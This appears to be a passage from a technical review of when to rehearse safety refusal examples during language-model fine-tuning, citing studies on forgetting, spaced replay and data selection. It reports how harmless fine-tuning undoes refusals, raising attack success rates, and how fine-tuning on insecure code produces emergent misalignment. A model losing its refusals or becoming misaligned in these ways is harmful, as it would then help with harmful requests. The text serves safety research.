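Any expanding schedule needs a unit of time. Training steps are a poor one, because their effect depends on the learning rate. *FOREVER* instead uses model time, which measures how far the parameters have moved. If Θₜ is the list of trainable parameters after step t, the size of one update is

Δₜ = ‖Θₜ − Θₜ₋₁‖,

and model time is the sum of these sizes since the current task began, τₜ = Δ₁ + … + Δₜ. The method works as follows:

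1. It adds up the update sizes over the first 24 steps of a task and calls the total one "model day".
2. It continues adding up update sizes as training goes on.
3. When the total reaches 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and then 30 model days, it pauses the new task for a review.
4. In each review, it trains twice through a store of old examples, which holds 2% of the training data from each earlier task.
5. During the review, it also pulls the parameters back towards their values at the end of the previous task. The pull is stronger when recent updates have been large.

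If every update were the same size, the reviews would come at steps 24, 48, 96, 168, 360 and 720. In practice, the seventh model day ended between steps 140 and 180, depending on the task, so model time stayed fairly close to the step count up to that point.

The two can diverge later in a run. In the earlier example of a 1,000-step run whose learning rate falls linearly to zero, the reviews would come at about steps 24, 49, 100, 183 and 463, assuming that update size is proportional to the learning rate. The run would last only 21 model days, so the review on day 30 would never happen, and the last 29% of the parameters' total movement would occur without rehearsal. A developer who used this schedule for safety would need to add a review near the end.

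*FOREVER* directly tests the first premise by tracking a 600-million-parameter language model's loss on old tasks while the model learned new ones. The loss rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, but by only 0.0003 per step between steps 240 and 300. About 69% of the total increase over 300 steps came in the first 120. This fits the forgetting curve, at least for ordinary language tasks.

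They then compared schedules with the same amount of replay. The table shows overall performance (the average score on all 15 tasks at the end of training) and backward transfer (the average change in score on earlier tasks).

| Gaps between reviews | Review times in model days | Overall performance | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding, standard | 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 | 42.5 | −2.8 |
| Expanding, doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 42.3 | −2.6 |
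| Expanding, square numbers | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 41.5 | −3.2 |
| Equal | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 40.9 | −3.6 |
| Shrinking | 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 (the order listed) | 37.2 | −7.8 |

This is the most direct evidence for expanding gaps in language models, but it comes from one small model and one order of tasks, with no safety data. The 1.6-point advantage over equal gaps is also modest. Lengthening the model day from 24 steps to 96 lowered overall performance by almost as much, 1.3 points.

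The schedules also differ in when their first and last reviews fall. Of the five reviews listed for each, the last comes on day 15 in the standard expanding schedule and on day 10 in the equal one. The expanding schedule may therefore have benefited from a more recent review. The shrinking schedule had no review until day 15, or about step 360 with equal updates, so its poor result may come from the long initial wait. A cleaner comparison would fix the times of the first and last reviews and vary only those in between.

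Another variant reviewed old examples only after training on each new task had finished. It also reached an overall performance of 40.9, but its backward transfer was worse, at −6.9. From overall performance and backward transfer, we can calculate the model's average score on each task just after learning it, which was 47.3 with reviews only at the end, 45.1 with the standard expanding schedule and 44.3 with equal gaps. Reviewing only at the end seems to have let the model learn new tasks better, but it then forgot more of them. This variant may not have had the same amount of replay as the others, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it is better to review during a task or after it.

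Timing was only one part of the method. Removing the pull towards the old parameters lowered overall performance from 42.5 to 39.9, a larger drop than switching to equal gaps caused. Counting time in steps instead of movement lowered performance to 41.3.

Model time is also an imperfect guide to forgetting. It measures the length of the path the parameters take, not their final distance from where they began. Twenty-four updates of size 1 in a straight line move the parameters by 24, while 24 such updates at right angles to one another move them by only about 4.9, yet both count as one model day. Forgetting also depends on the direction of the movement, as the curvature approximation implies. Model time corrects for the size of updates, but a developer would still have to test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

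### MSSR: estimating memory strength

Other methods estimate how well the model remembers each stored example. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, give each example a memory strength m and a stability S. Between reviews, strength falls at each step according to

m ← m · e^(−h), where h = (α + γφ(loss)) / S.

Here α is a basic rate of forgetting, φ(loss) is larger for examples on which the model does badly, and γ sets how much that matters. Higher stability slows the decline. A review resets m to 1 and raises stability by an amount proportional to

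(S_max − S)^β · e^(−ρΔt) · (1 − m)^κ,

plus some random noise. Δt is the time since the last review, S_max is a ceiling on stability, and β, ρ and κ are constants. The last factor is small if the review comes too soon, when m is still close to 1. The middle factor is small if it comes too late. Suppose that strength falls by about 10% per step, ρ is 0.05 and κ is 1. The product of these two factors is then 0.09 after a gap of one step, 0.38 after 11 steps and 0.08 after 50.

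The equations thus assume a best gap between rehearsals, much as Landauer's early theory of the spacing effect did. But m and S are stored in a separate record, not measured from the network. Raising S does not make the network forget more slowly, so only an experiment can show whether the estimate is useful.

MSSR uses memory strength mainly to choose which examples to replay, favoring the weakest. A separate formula sets the time of each review. If Δₖ is the kth gap, the next one is

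Δₖ₊₁ = Δₖ(1 + ηe^(−ρ′k)),

where η and ρ′ are constants. With a first gap of 10 steps, η = 1 and ρ′ = 0.5, the gaps are about 10, 16, 22, 27 and 31 steps, so they grow by less each time. The formula does not include the loss, which means that the timing does not respond to how much the model has actually forgotten. The share of old examples in each review also falls over time, so MSSR concentrates rehearsal early in two ways.

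Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. The table gives the average of their scores on the two kinds of mathematics and MMLU. "Triggered by loss" means replay began when the loss showed signs of instability, and "triggered by accuracy" means it began when accuracy on earlier tasks fell.

| Replay schedule | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
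|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.5 | 52.5 | 52.1 |
| Fixed intervals | 49.2 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| Triggered by loss | 49.3 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
| Triggered by accuracy | 49.9 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| MSSR timing only | 49.6 | 53.2 | 54.3 |
| MSSR timing and choice of examples | 50.8 | 54.4 | 54.5 |

Across the three models, the timing formula alone beat fixed intervals by 0.4, 0.2 and 1.5 points. The full method gained 1.4 to 1.7 points, so choosing weaker examples probably mattered at least as much as timing for two of the models. In a separate comparison, gaps of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 averaged 78.5% accuracy, against 76.1% for a constant gap of 3. All strategies had the same number of training steps, but they may have replayed different numbers of examples.

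Replay triggered by a drop in accuracy did about as well as MSSR's timing formula. It takes more work because the developer has to keep testing the model, and it starts only after the model has begun to forget. But it responds to the model's measured behavior, which would be a large advantage if refusals do not follow the expected forgetting curve.

### Spaced Repetition Training

Atreya and colleagues took the rule for their method, Spaced Repetition Training, from SuperMemo-2, a flashcard algorithm. Each training example has an ease factor E, which starts at 2.5 and controls how quickly its gaps grow. When the example comes up for review, the program calculates its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is lower when the model predicts the text better. It converts the perplexity to a quality score q from 0 to 5, where 5 is best, and updates the ease factor:

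E ← max(1.3, E + 0.1 − (5 − q)(0.08 + 0.02(5 − q))).

A score of 5 raises E by 0.1, a score of 4 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 3 lowers it by 0.14. The next review is due 1 step after the first successful review and 6 steps after the second. After that, the program multiplies the previous gap by E and rounds up. A score below 3 counts as forgetting and resets the gap to 1.

For example, suppose an example scores 4 at its first four reviews, drops to 2 at the fifth and then recovers.

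| Training step | Quality score | Ease factor after review | Steps until next review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.50 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.50 | 15 |
| 22 | 4 | 2.50 | 38 |
| 60 | 2 | 2.18 | 1 |
| 61 | 4 | 2.18 | 1 |
| 62 | 4 | 2.18 | 6 |
| 68 | 4 | 2.18 | 14 |

The third gap was 15 steps the first time and 14 after the lapse, because the ease factor had fallen. Unlike the fixed list of days in *FOREVER*, this schedule expands only while the model keeps predicting the example well.

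Atreya and colleagues tested the method by continuing to pretrain two models on newer Wikipedia text and then asking them multiple-choice questions about older text. Both their method and uniform replay, which picks old examples at random, drew up to 20% of each batch from the older text. The table gives accuracy on questions about the older text.

| Training | TinyLlama (1.1B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) |
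|---|---|---|
| Before the new text | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| No replay | 11.7% | 43.0% |
| Uniform replay | 25.2% | 46.2% |
| Spaced Repetition Training | 49.0% | 51.6% |

Some of TinyLlama's large gain may come from retaining the ability to answer in the right format, not from retaining more facts. The questions follow the four-option format of MMLU, so guessing would score about 25%. A model that scores 11.7% has probably lost the ability to answer in that format, however much knowledge it retains.

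The result also depends heavily on the replay fraction. In separate runs, TinyLlama scored 49.6% on older text when old examples made up 20% of the batch, but 23.6% at 5% and 23.4% at 35%. If well-timed reviews were the main cause, a somewhat larger share of old text should not have halved the score.

It is also unclear how often the program could review examples on schedule. All 31,729 old examples were due within the first few steps, but a batch of 32, for instance, would have at most six slots for old text. Reviewing every old example once would then take almost 5,300 steps. Until then, examples due for a second review would compete for slots with many that had not yet had their first.

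The larger model's 5.4-point advantage is more plausible, but the comparison with uniform replay still changes several things at once. The program also schedules the new examples, and it fills unused slots for old text with new text, so the 20% is only a maximum. Replaying the highest-perplexity examples without any intervals gave TinyLlama 27.4%, which suggests that the method does more than pick hard examples. To isolate timing, an experimenter would have to replay the same old examples equally often under both schedules.

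### Searching for a schedule

Researchers can search for a schedule that works instead of borrowing a rule from human memory. Klasson and colleagues first showed that timing mattered in a simple case. A network learned to tell apart the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. It could replay ten images from the first task, but only while learning one of the later tasks. Average accuracy at the end was best when it replayed them during the last task, as recency would predict.

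They then used a search program to try many schedules for which old tasks to replay during each new one. With a store of ten examples, accuracy on the digit tasks was 97.9% under the best schedule, compared with 94.0% when every old task was replayed equally. On a harder set of image tasks, the search settled on an irregular schedule that a single expanding pattern would not have reproduced. Some tasks came back at growing or varying intervals, while others needed little replay at first.

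Searching requires many complete training runs, which would take a lot of compute for a large language model. A simpler rule that needs less compute replayed only those tasks whose accuracy had fallen below a set share of its best level. On the harder image tasks, accuracy was 57.3% with this rule and 47.7% with equal replay, but on one of the simpler sets the rule was no better. Equal replay did better when the store of examples was larger, and Klasson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of choosing the threshold. Their results support responding to measured forgetting when replay is scarce, but they come from small image classifiers, not language models.

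### What should trigger safety rehearsal?

A developer who wants to rehearse in response to forgetting has to decide what to measure. The loss on stored refusals requires the least extra computation, since training already calculates it. But this loss can stay low while the model becomes unsafe.

A flashcard rule based on perplexity could give a refusal a high score and postpone its next review even after the model has become much less likely to begin it, because the loss averages over all the refusal's tokens. Suppose a stored refusal has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 99%. The perplexity is 1.01. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of the first token to 30% and leaves the rest unchanged, the perplexity rises only to 1.07, because the other 19 tokens are still easy to predict once the refusal has begun. But the model begins its answer that way only 30% of the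 time, and it may comply in many of the other cases.

Measuring the loss on only the first few tokens would avoid this problem, but a model that has rehearsed the same stored requests many times may still refuse those and comply with new ones. The signal should therefore come from periodic tests of the attack success rate on harmful requests that are not in the rehearsal data. For the final evaluation, the developer needs a third set of requests, because a schedule tuned to one set may look better on that set than on others.

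Such a trigger also has to account for over-refusal. If a rise in the attack success rate always leads to more refusal training and nothing counteracts it, the model may end up refusing too much. When the model begins to refuse harmless test requests, the program should instead rehearse helpful answers to requests that only look harmful.

If the true attack success rate is 5%, a test with 100 requests will typically be off by about 2 percentage points by chance. A trigger set to respond to a rise of 2 points would therefore often go off when nothing had changed, while a much higher threshold would let real damage build up first. A delay in the middle of a run does little harm if later rehearsal repairs the damage, but near the end there may be no steps left for repair. Whatever the earlier tests showed, the developer should test the model shortly before the run ends, while there is still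 time to rehearse.

SafeAnchor, a method for preserving safety behavior during fine-tuning, also uses triggered replay. To test whether such a trigger improves timing, an experimenter could count the safety examples replayed in one run, then replay the same examples at evenly spaced steps in a second run. If both runs ended with the same attack success and over-refusal rates, the trigger would have been useful only for deciding how much to rehearse.

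## Rehearsing at the start or at the end of a run

A test near the end of a run shows how a model behaves at that point, but not how it will behave after further training. The best time to rehearse may depend on which behavior matters more.

### Performance and durability

Psychologists make a similar distinction between performance and learning. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define performance as what people can do during training and learning as what lasts, which researchers measure with tests of long-term retention or transfer to new situations. They conclude that performance is often an unreliable guide to learning. In Karpicke and Roediger's word-pair experiment, for example, the expanding schedule was ahead after ten minutes but behind after two days.

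People can also retain something they fail to recall on a test. Ebbinghaus measured this as savings, the percentage reduction in effort when relearning the material. If a list took 20 repetitions to learn and 8 to relearn, the savings are 60%. A person can therefore score badly on a test and still have learned something that makes later study faster.

In fine-tuning, performance is how well the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Durability is how much of that behavior survives further training without rehearsal. A company that runs its own model and never fine-tunes it again mainly needs good performance. A developer that publishes the parameters also needs durability, because anyone can train the model further.

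A model's attack success rate can differ widely before and after harmless training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with chat models that already refused most harmful requests, and trained some copies further on 256 or about 10,000 refusals. They then trained all the parameters of each copy for 25 steps on 100 harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the attack success rate before and after the harmless training, averaged over two runs.

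| Extra refusals | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-7B, before | Qwen2.5-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 7.3% | 63.6% |
| 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 0% | 72.4% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 0% | 67.5% |

All four copies with extra refusals had a perfect score before the harmless training, but afterwards their attack success rates ranged from 59.6% to 85.7%. In both models, adding 256 refusals improved the score before the harmless training and worsened it afterwards. The same happened with another set of harmless instructions. This experiment varied the amount of safety training, not its timing, but it shows that a developer who compares schedules only at the final checkpoint could pick the less durable one.

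### The case for the end

The simplest reason to rehearse late is retroactive interference. In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training position using ordinary text. They divided Wikipedia articles into eight batches and trained a 636-million-parameter model on each batch once. They put each batch in every position in turn, shuffled the others, and measured how well the final model predicted that batch's text. The later a batch came, the better the model tended to predict it.

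The model also predicted new text better when batches resembling that text came later in training. The position of dissimilar batches had little or no consistent effect. These results are relevant to whether a model refuses new requests.

Eight batches can come in 40,320 orders, far too many to try. Yang and colleagues therefore also estimated the results without retraining. They trained the model in one order and saved its parameters θₜ after each step. In another order, the parameters at the same step would be γₜ. If Γ is the update that a batch B causes, then

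Γ(γₜ, B) ≈ Γ(θₜ, B) + (γₜ − θₜ)∇Γ(θₜ, B).

The first term is the update at the saved parameters, and the second corrects for the difference between the two sets of parameters. This requires only 64 combinations of checkpoint and batch. The estimates of final perplexity were off by 0.0165 on average, only slightly better than the 0.0205 error from random guesses within the range of true results. Adding a second-order term reduced the error to 0.0085. The recency pattern doesn't depend on these estimates, since it also appeared when the researchers retrained the model in different orders.

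Their equations use a constant learning rate, and a rate that falls to zero could cancel the advantage of coming last.

A model's activations also reflect the order of its training. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with invented ones so the model could not rely on what it already knew. When they averaged the model's activations for each set, the six averages lined up in the order of training. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, distinguished people in the first set from people in the last about 90% of the time, even for people left out of the probe's own training.

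When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on an earlier set again, that set moved to the "most recent" end of the line. But after they trained it for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first set from the last about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Late rehearsal can therefore make old material look recent without erasing the effects of the original order. The experiment did not test whether the model remembered recent material better, and it did not involve safety.

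A more direct argument for rehearsing at the end is that a small amount of corrective training can seem to repair a misaligned model. In the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then on correct code. After 35 steps of four correct examples each, or 140 in total, only 0.1% of the model's answers to 44 open-ended prompts still counted as misaligned, because of a single ambiguous answer. The paper gives the number of correct examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but even 200 is only about 3% of the number that caused the misalignment.

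Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps lowered the rate to 0.5%, even though health is unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. A few bad examples at that stage might have as much influence as the few good ones did here.

The repair was incomplete, though. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with correct code. Good examples on another subject may therefore stop misbehavior from spreading without removing the narrow behavior that caused it.

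In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically which examples work. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). They fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination, then on good answers from each of the twelve. Most combinations brought emergent misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. This suggests that the subject of the corrective examples matters little, but it does not show how many are needed.

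### A dispute about fast repair

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned whether such repairs are as fast as they look. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model then stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice.

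But the safe answers in the researchers' data were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the apparently instant repair largely disappeared, and renewed training on risky advice made the model misaligned again. The loss of lasting protection is clearer than the loss of the instant repair, because the researchers also report a trend toward realignment with the matched data.

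Length could have this effect because a longer answer gives the model more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples may amount to more training than 40 short ones. The model may also learn to write long, careful answers, which a judge could rate as safer.

The finding shows that anyone who compares early with late rehearsal should check the length of the examples. Refusals are often much shorter than answers to ordinary requests, so a block of refusals at the end may teach a model to be brief as well as to refuse. The finding doesn't refute the experiment with GPT-4o, though. Rao and colleagues used a single model, and the OpenAI researchers wrote correct and insecure code for the same requests, which makes a large difference in length between the two less likely.

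This dispute is about emergent misalignment, not refusals. Rao and colleagues also tried a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong sign of misalignment.

### Why refusals break and recover easily

Guo and colleagues did measure refusals, and they also found fast repair. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. As described earlier, Ung and colleagues got similar results on other safety tasks with 5% of the original safety data.

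Guo and colleagues propose that the fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. They support this with three experiments:

- **Reading the layers.** They converted the activations at each layer into scores for words, as if that layer were the last. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the middle and late layers. But the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.
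- **Swapping activations.** They copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the point where it was about to begin its answer. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing.
- **Supplying the first words.** They made the fine-tuned models begin their answers with "I'm sorry". Without any retraining, the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000.

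The first experiment is the most informative. Swapping the final layer's activations would change the first word wherever in the model the damage had occurred, because those activations determine that word. Starting the response with an apology probably makes a model refuse harmless requests too, so it does not show that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Even so, the account fits McGeoch's theory of response competition, in which the old response survives but a stronger one overrides it. The first 256 refusals had brought the attack success rate to 0%, and 10 examples were later enough to bring it back down, which would mean savings of 96%. But the original Llama model complied with only 6.2% of harmful requests, so it may never have needed all 256. A proper measure of savings would compare the smallest number of examples that works the first time with the smallest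 number that works after the damage.

The low attack success rates after repair may hide over-refusal. Guo and colleagues checked for side effects with tests of knowledge and reading comprehension, which don't measure over-refusal. Most scores on these tests changed little during recovery after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, but one Llama model lost 10.6 percentage points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

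If late rehearsal only shifts the balance between refusing and complying, fine-tuning on another 100 harmless examples might shift it back. Fast recovery is therefore a good reason to rehearse before releasing a model, but it is weak evidence that the model's refusals will last. To test durability fairly, researchers could repair a model with late rehearsal, fine-tune it on harmless data again and compare it with a model that had safety examples throughout.

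Fear extinction in animals is a loose comparison. An animal that has learned to fear a tone paired with a shock gradually stops reacting if it keeps hearing the tone without the shock. The fear can return with time, in a new place or after a reminder, so *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes extinction as new learning that competes with the fear memory. Safety training at the end of a run might likewise suppress compliance with harmful requests without removing it.

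*Retrieval and Reconsolidation Accounts of Fear Extinction* describes an experiment in which playing rats 53 tones at five-second intervals reduced their fear a day later, but the fear had returned by day 21. The fear did not return when rats heard a few tones before the main session, which suggests that the timing of extinction can affect how long its effect lasts.

However, the evidence does not show that spacing out the tones helps. *Temporal factors in the extinction of fear in inbred mouse strains* reports that 20-minute intervals made extinction less effective. In *The impact of temporal distribution on fear extinction learning*, massed training also worked better than spaced training, and fear reappeared during the second spaced session. At most, this research suggests that a suppressed response may return and that spacing does not reliably prevent this.

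### The case for the start

Early safety training could make refusals more durable if later learning builds on it. The most relevant experiment is on pretraining, not fine-tuning. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They used three kinds of safety data:

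- harmful web text rewritten to explain why the behavior it describes is dangerous
- conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests
- harmful text with a special tag inserted at random places, so that the model learns to associate the tag with such text

One model had these data from the start of pretraining, while others got them only after 20% or 60% of the tokens. Until then, these others trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. Another model trained on filtered text throughout.

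The researchers tested the models after pretraining, again after a standard round of instruction tuning that included refusals, and finally after one pass through school mathematics problems. They generated answers with both ordinary sampling and a method called SafeBeam. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the model's ten most likely tokens. SafeBeam keeps ten possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half that are most likely, according to the model, to lead to the tag for harmful text. The table shows which starting points gave the safest answers.

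| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After harmless mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |
| Against optimized jailbreak text | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The differences were clearest after the mathematics training, which tested durability. With ordinary sampling, an earlier start also led to slightly fewer refusals of harmless requests, so the models did not become safer just by refusing more. With SafeBeam, an earlier start led to slightly more of these refusals, but the answers the models gave were more helpful.

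It makes sense that SafeBeam does better when rehearsal starts at 0%, because the method depends on how well the model has learned the tag. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such tag, so the results for ordinary sampling are more relevant to it. They favor starting fairly early, but not necessarily at the very beginning. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning from general, safe text first.

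The abstract's conclusion changed between the paper's first and second versions. In the version dated January 13, 2026, the conclusion is that earlier interventions generally make models more robust. This oversimplifies the table, in which interventions that started at 20% or 60% often did better than those that started at 0%.

Starting later also meant less safety training, as the researchers acknowledge. Training included safety data for all 600 billion tokens when it started at 0%, for the last 480 billion when it started at 20%, and for the last 240 billion when it started at 60%. The larger amount of safety data may therefore explain the advantage of 20% over 60% after mathematics training. It can't explain the advantage of 20% over 0%, because the model that started at 20% had less safety data.

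A bigger obstacle to using this as evidence for early rehearsal is that every model given the safety data kept training on it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore compared longer and shorter periods that all ended at the same point, rather than safety data at the start with safety data at the end. That comparison would require a model trained on the same number of safety tokens early on and then none for the rest of pretraining.

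Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, came closer to testing this, but with ordinary skills. They trained models with 150 million parameters for 4 billion tokens, mostly on general web text. Their target data, which they could repeat, was 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instruction following. The usual approach is to train on all the general text first and all the target data last. They compared this with mixing general text into the final stage and moving some of the target data earlier.

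The benefit was measured as data efficiency, which is how many times more target data the usual approach would need to reach the same loss on the target subject. The table shows the best results when both stages were part of one continuous run.

| Target data | General text mixed into the final stage | Best schedule when target data could also come earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.53 times | 1.53 times |
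| Mathematics | 1.85 times | 2.49 times |
| Following instructions | 2.06 times | 4.80 times |

Moving some target data earlier gave a large extra benefit for following instructions, a smaller one for mathematics and none for code. Saving all of it for the end was therefore not the best use of scarce data, even though the researchers measured only final performance, where recency should help most. One possible reason is that a single late block repeats the same examples many times in close succession.

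Mixing in general text helped most when all the target data came in the final stage. For code, it didn't help when three-quarters of the target data had appeared in the first stage. If safety examples behave the same way, a model trained on some of them early may depend less on the exact mixture later.

Surprisingly, replay also improved the new abilities, though it is usually used to protect old ones. Kotha and Liang found the same in larger models. Mixing general instructions into the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model improved its success at navigating websites by up to 4.5%. Mixing general text into its training on Basque improved its accuracy on questions in that language by 2%. Rehearsal therefore need not hurt performance on the new task. However, these experiments replayed general data rather than refusals, and they measured neither refusals nor durability.

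None of these studies compared placing the same safety examples at the start of a fine-tuning run with placing them at the end. If only the final checkpoint matters, there is stronger evidence for placing them at the end, as long as the learning rate is still high enough for them to have an effect. If someone will train the model further, including safety examples both early and late makes more sense than moving them all to the start, where the rest of the run could undo their effect.

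### When the same material returns in a cycle

Rehearsal in repeated blocks covers both the start and the end of a run, but performance may not fall steadily between blocks. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 100 news articles in a fixed order, with ten steps on each article, and repeated the sequence five times.

As expected, the model's loss on the first article rose once it had moved on to others. But during the second pass, this loss peaked at around the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article came up again, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The researchers call this anticipatory recovery and measure it as

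recovery score = (highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous training on it).

For example, if the loss is 1.0 right after training on an article, rises to 2.0 and falls to 1.4 before the article returns, the score is 0.6. Larger models generally had higher scores. When the researchers shuffled the other articles on each pass, the loss kept rising until the first article returned.

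Articles that are close together in the cycle seem to develop similar effects on the parameters, so training on one also lowers the loss on its neighbors. This explanation is simpler than the one the name suggests, which is that the model expects the next article. It also fits the finding that training on an article lowers the loss on the previous article almost as much as on the next one, which would be odd if the model had learned what comes next.

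The same could happen if a run repeats its task data and safety blocks in a fixed order. Safety would then be lowest partway through the gap between safety blocks. A test just before each block would miss that low point, and a run that stopped there would produce a less safe model than the tests had suggested. The experiment measured loss on the same articles the model had trained on, so it is unclear whether refusals of new requests would recover in this way. Testing at several points in the gap would show whether they do, and shuffling the task data on each pass should largely prevent this pattern.

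## Timing compared with amount, content and learning rate

Most developers who rehearse safety examples shuffle them into the task data. A sceptic could argue that a special schedule would add little if the right number of well-chosen examples already keeps a model refusing harmful requests. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, mixing in safety examples as a tenth of the data lowered Llama 3's average share of harmful responses from 6.28% to 0.58%, so a better schedule could lower it by at most another 0.58 percentage points.

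The same method leaves more room for improvement in other models. It lowered Mistral's share of harmful responses from 45.54% to 13.68%. The sceptic's case therefore depends on how much a developer can achieve by changing things other than timing.

### Amount

Developers rarely publish the safety data they used, so Fang and colleagues' method, GR-SAP, prompts the model to write requests on safety topics and then answer them. A second model flags the unsafe answers, and the researchers replace these with safe ones before adding the examples to the fine-tuning data.

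They tested replay fractions from 0 to 30% while keeping the total number of examples fixed, and chose 10% as their default. On one set of jailbreak prompts, OLMo 2's share of harmful responses after mathematics training fell from 2.94% without rehearsal to 1.67% with 10% replay. But more rehearsal was sometimes worse, as when Llama 3's share rose from 0.86% to 8.07% as the fraction approached 30%.

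Fang and colleagues suggest that too much generated data adds noise. Their theory does not predict this. Its upper bound on the loss of safety includes a term proportional to (1 − r)/r, where r is the replay fraction, and this term shrinks by almost three-quarters as r rises from 10% to 30%. A change in content may be part of the explanation. The researchers tried to draw half of the safety examples from requests that the model had first answered unsafely, but these usually made up less than 10% of the generated data. A run with more rehearsal could use them up and rely on easier requests.

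Pham and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 general instructions and varied the number of safety examples added to them. The table gives the attack success rate on prompts strengthened with jailbreak techniques. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals balanced across kinds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
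| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Going from 50 to 250 random examples lowered the rate by 36 points, while going from 500 to 1,000 lowered it by less than 2. Over-refusal kept rising with more examples.

### Content

Careful selection helped most when there were few examples. Pham and colleagues compared four types of example by adding 50 of each. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harm more than safe but compliant answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, or ordinary helpful answers.

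Their abstract and the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025), both report up to 41% less harmfulness from 0.05% more data. The 41% appears to come from a run with 100 examples, in which the average harm score fell from 2.37 to 1.39 on a scale from 0 to 4. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, and even the smallest set they tested, with 50 examples, was 0.25%. Adding 100 randomly selected examples reduced the score by 22%, so the selection method accounts for only part of the effect. The best result may also be partly due to chance, since the same method did slightly worse with 150 examples.

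Safety examples from a poor source can do more damage than using none. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from two public collections, either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Safety data | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
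|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe. Fang and colleagues found the same for Llama 3, whose share of harmful responses rose from 6.28% to 31.60% with BeaverTails at a replay fraction of 10%. Both groups blame noisy or low-quality examples. Many of the safe answers in BeaverTails are also not refusals.

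Zhang and colleagues look for requests that the model would currently answer. They average the model's activations over 100 refusals and over 100 compliant answers, then measure how much closer each candidate's refusal is to the refusal average than the model's own answer is. They add the candidates with the largest difference to the training data. Fang and colleagues also found such requests useful. When they removed the requests that Llama 3 had answered unsafely, 4.99% of its responses after fine-tuning were harmful, compared with 0.58% when they kept these requests and corrected the answers.

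### Learning rate and other settings

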